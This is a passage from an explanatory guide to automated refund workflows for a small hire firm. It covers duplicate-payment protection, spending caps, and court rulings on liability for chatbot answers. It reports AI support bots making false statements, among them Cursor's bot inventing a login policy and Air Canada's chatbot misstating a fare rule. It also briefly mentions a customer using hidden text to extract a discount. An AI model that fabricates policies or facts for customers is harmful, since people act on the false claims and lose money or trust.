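If the payment service supports it, giving each payment a unique number prevents the duplicates that retries and replays can cause. The chain sends the number with its request, and the service stores it with the result. If the same number arrives again, the service returns the stored result without moving any money.

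The protection depends on where the number comes from. If the chain creates a new one at each attempt, the service treats every attempt as a new payment. A number based on the run stays the same through automatic retries. But a replay may count as a new run, and a second email from the same customer starts one. The hire firm can instead build the number from the order and the reason for the refund, for example "4471-early-return". Both emails about the generator then produce the same number, and the customer gets the $80 only once.

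Staff should use the same method for corrections, so that two people working through the same list don't both charge the same customer $40. The owner also needs to know how long the service stores each number. If it deletes them after a day, replaying Friday's runs on Monday could pay everyone again.

### What a cap saves over a weekend

A cap on total credits would have stopped the weekend's credits, but unique numbers wouldn't have, because each credit was the first on its order. Suppose the firm sets a limit of $200 a day, and genuine credits have used $120 of it on Friday. The table also shows the separate $800 weekly balance described earlier, with $600 spent by Friday evening.

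| Limit on total credits | Friday evening | Saturday | Sunday | Monday before 8 a.m. | Wrong credits | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 30 | $1,200 |
| $200 a day | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 16 | $640 |
| $800 a week | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | $200 |

The daily cap saves only about half because the fault touches four calendar days and the allowance renews every midnight. Its main value is limiting the maximum loss. If 300 customers had written in, the loss would have been $12,000 without a cap and $680 with one. The weekly balance does best here because it was nearly empty. If the same fault had begun just after Monday's top-up, the loss could have reached the full $800.

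An hourly cap is designed for sudden bursts of activity. A cap of $80 an hour would contain an attacker who sends 200 emails in one evening, but over the 63 hours of this weekend it would allow more than $5,000. A business can add a daily or weekly cap for faults that nobody notices.

The cap can also prevent an alert. The firm's alert goes out when credits exceed $300 in a day, which can't happen under a $200 cap. The chain should instead alert someone the first time the cap blocks a credit, and send that message to a phone if nobody reads the inbox at weekends. Blocked credits should go to staff, because if the chain saves them for the next day, the cap only spreads the loss over a longer period.

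Zapier has a built-in limit of this kind, called flood protection, which holds runs when one check for new data sets off 100 or more steps. *Cost effective solutions for managing held zap runs* describes a business that expected 15 to 20 card charges a day to reach its spreadsheet. The link between the two programs rewrote the whole sheet each time, and thousands of runs were held. Thirty emails spread over a weekend would not trigger flood protection.

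### An invented policy at Cursor

In April 2025, a customer service reply caused damage that no spending cap could have limited. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere, were logged out when they switched between devices. One asked customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI system, which said this was expected under a new login policy that did not in fact exist. eWeek reports that the email described one device per subscription as a security feature.

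The company learned of the mistake from its customers. The user posted the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, where many programmers took the policy seriously because they use several computers. Some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, then wrote on Reddit that no such policy existed, apologised, and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes a report in *The Register*, adds that the company refunded the user and began labelling AI replies.

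The login bug made customers write in, and the AI system gave them a plausible reason for it, so they had less cause to report a bug. Correcting only the first user would not have been enough, because others had already acted on the public posts. Nobody outside the company knows how many people cancelled. Cursor kept using automated support. That December, Nolan (2025) reported in *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* that the help desk was handling 80% of support tickets from the company's own employees, who can check an odd answer with a colleague more easily than customers can.

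Public reports don't say that Cursor used a no-code platform. For chains built on no-code platforms, the record from 2026 is mostly forum posts about runs that wouldn't stop, with no count of the money lost or the people affected.

### Who answers for the harm

The best-known legal decision on an automated reply is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that they could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website said the airline didn't accept applications after travel. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal replied that the chatbot is part of the company's website, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another.

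Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline also cited its contract terms but never supplied them. An employee had admitted a year earlier that the chatbot used "misleading words", yet the airline offered only a $200 coupon. It had to pay C$812.02, including C$161.14 in interest and fees that a prompt refund would have avoided.

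In May 2026, a German court went further and treated the answers of a beauty clinic's chatbot as the company's own commercial conduct. The chatbot had falsely told visitors that the clinic's two managing directors were medical specialists. The court rejected the company's arguments that the system worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that its source material contained no false claim. The judgment is available from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued.

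After the association's warning letter, the clinic quickly switched off the chatbot, added an instruction to answer neutrally and installed a keyword filter. The court counted this against the clinic, as proof that it controlled the chatbot and could have added the same protections before launch. The court still saw a risk of repetition because the clinic had refused to sign a formal promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. It ordered the clinic to pay €260 and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for further breaches. The court allowed an appeal, and the ruling wasn't final as of June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

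According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the two decisions suggest that courts may effectively hold companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they were careful. The Canadian decision doesn't establish strict liability, because it was based on a lack of reasonable care. A firm with test results and a monitoring log would have a better defence to a claim like Moffatt's than to a German injunction, which doesn't require fault.

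A Chinese court reached the opposite result. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that a general AI platform gave a user the wrong location for a university campus and offered 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise didn't bind the developer. The decision gives the hire firm little reassurance, because the firm's chain answers in its name about its own orders.

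DLA Piper found no comparable American ruling as of June 2026. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, Utah's consumer protection director said that "the chatbot did it" would be no excuse for deceptive practices in the state.

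*The Bot Gave Away the Store* explains apparent authority, under which a foolish promise may bind a business if its conduct led a customer reasonably to believe that its agent could make the offer. In the case it discusses, a chatbot produced an invalid discount code, and the owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. A hire firm's customer who receives an ordinary-looking $40 discount has a stronger claim than someone who used hidden text to obtain a month's free hire.

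The firm probably can't recover much of the cost from its suppliers. The terms set by platforms and AI companies commonly leave customers responsible for how they use the service and for checking its output. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026), a personal blog post, cites an insurance industry report that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. For a firm that pays $50 a month, that would be $600, half of what the weekend cost. The owner should read the contract and ask the insurer whether the firm's policy covers mistakes by automated systems.

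### Duties under data protection and AI law

The weekend's credits didn't reveal any personal data, but a reply that sends one customer's address to another is a personal data breach under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The firm must report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the firm must also tell the people affected. It must record every breach, even those it doesn't report. These duties apply to small firms too, and Britain has similar rules. American state laws usually cover narrower kinds of data, such as a name together with a card number.

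The GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by a machine if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Refusing a $40 credit probably doesn't qualify, but rejecting a job applicant might. Either way, wrong personal data needs correcting in the customer sheet and in any copies that other chains have made.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The duty applies to the system's provider, and a firm that builds a chain and runs it under its own name may count as one. Wherever a firm's customers live, an easy precaution is to end each automated reply with a line saying that an AI wrote it and giving a phone number for a person. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from January 1, businesses in California must try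 to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back. A small firm with Californian customers should check whether the rule covers it before letting a chain answer its inbox unattended over a weekend.
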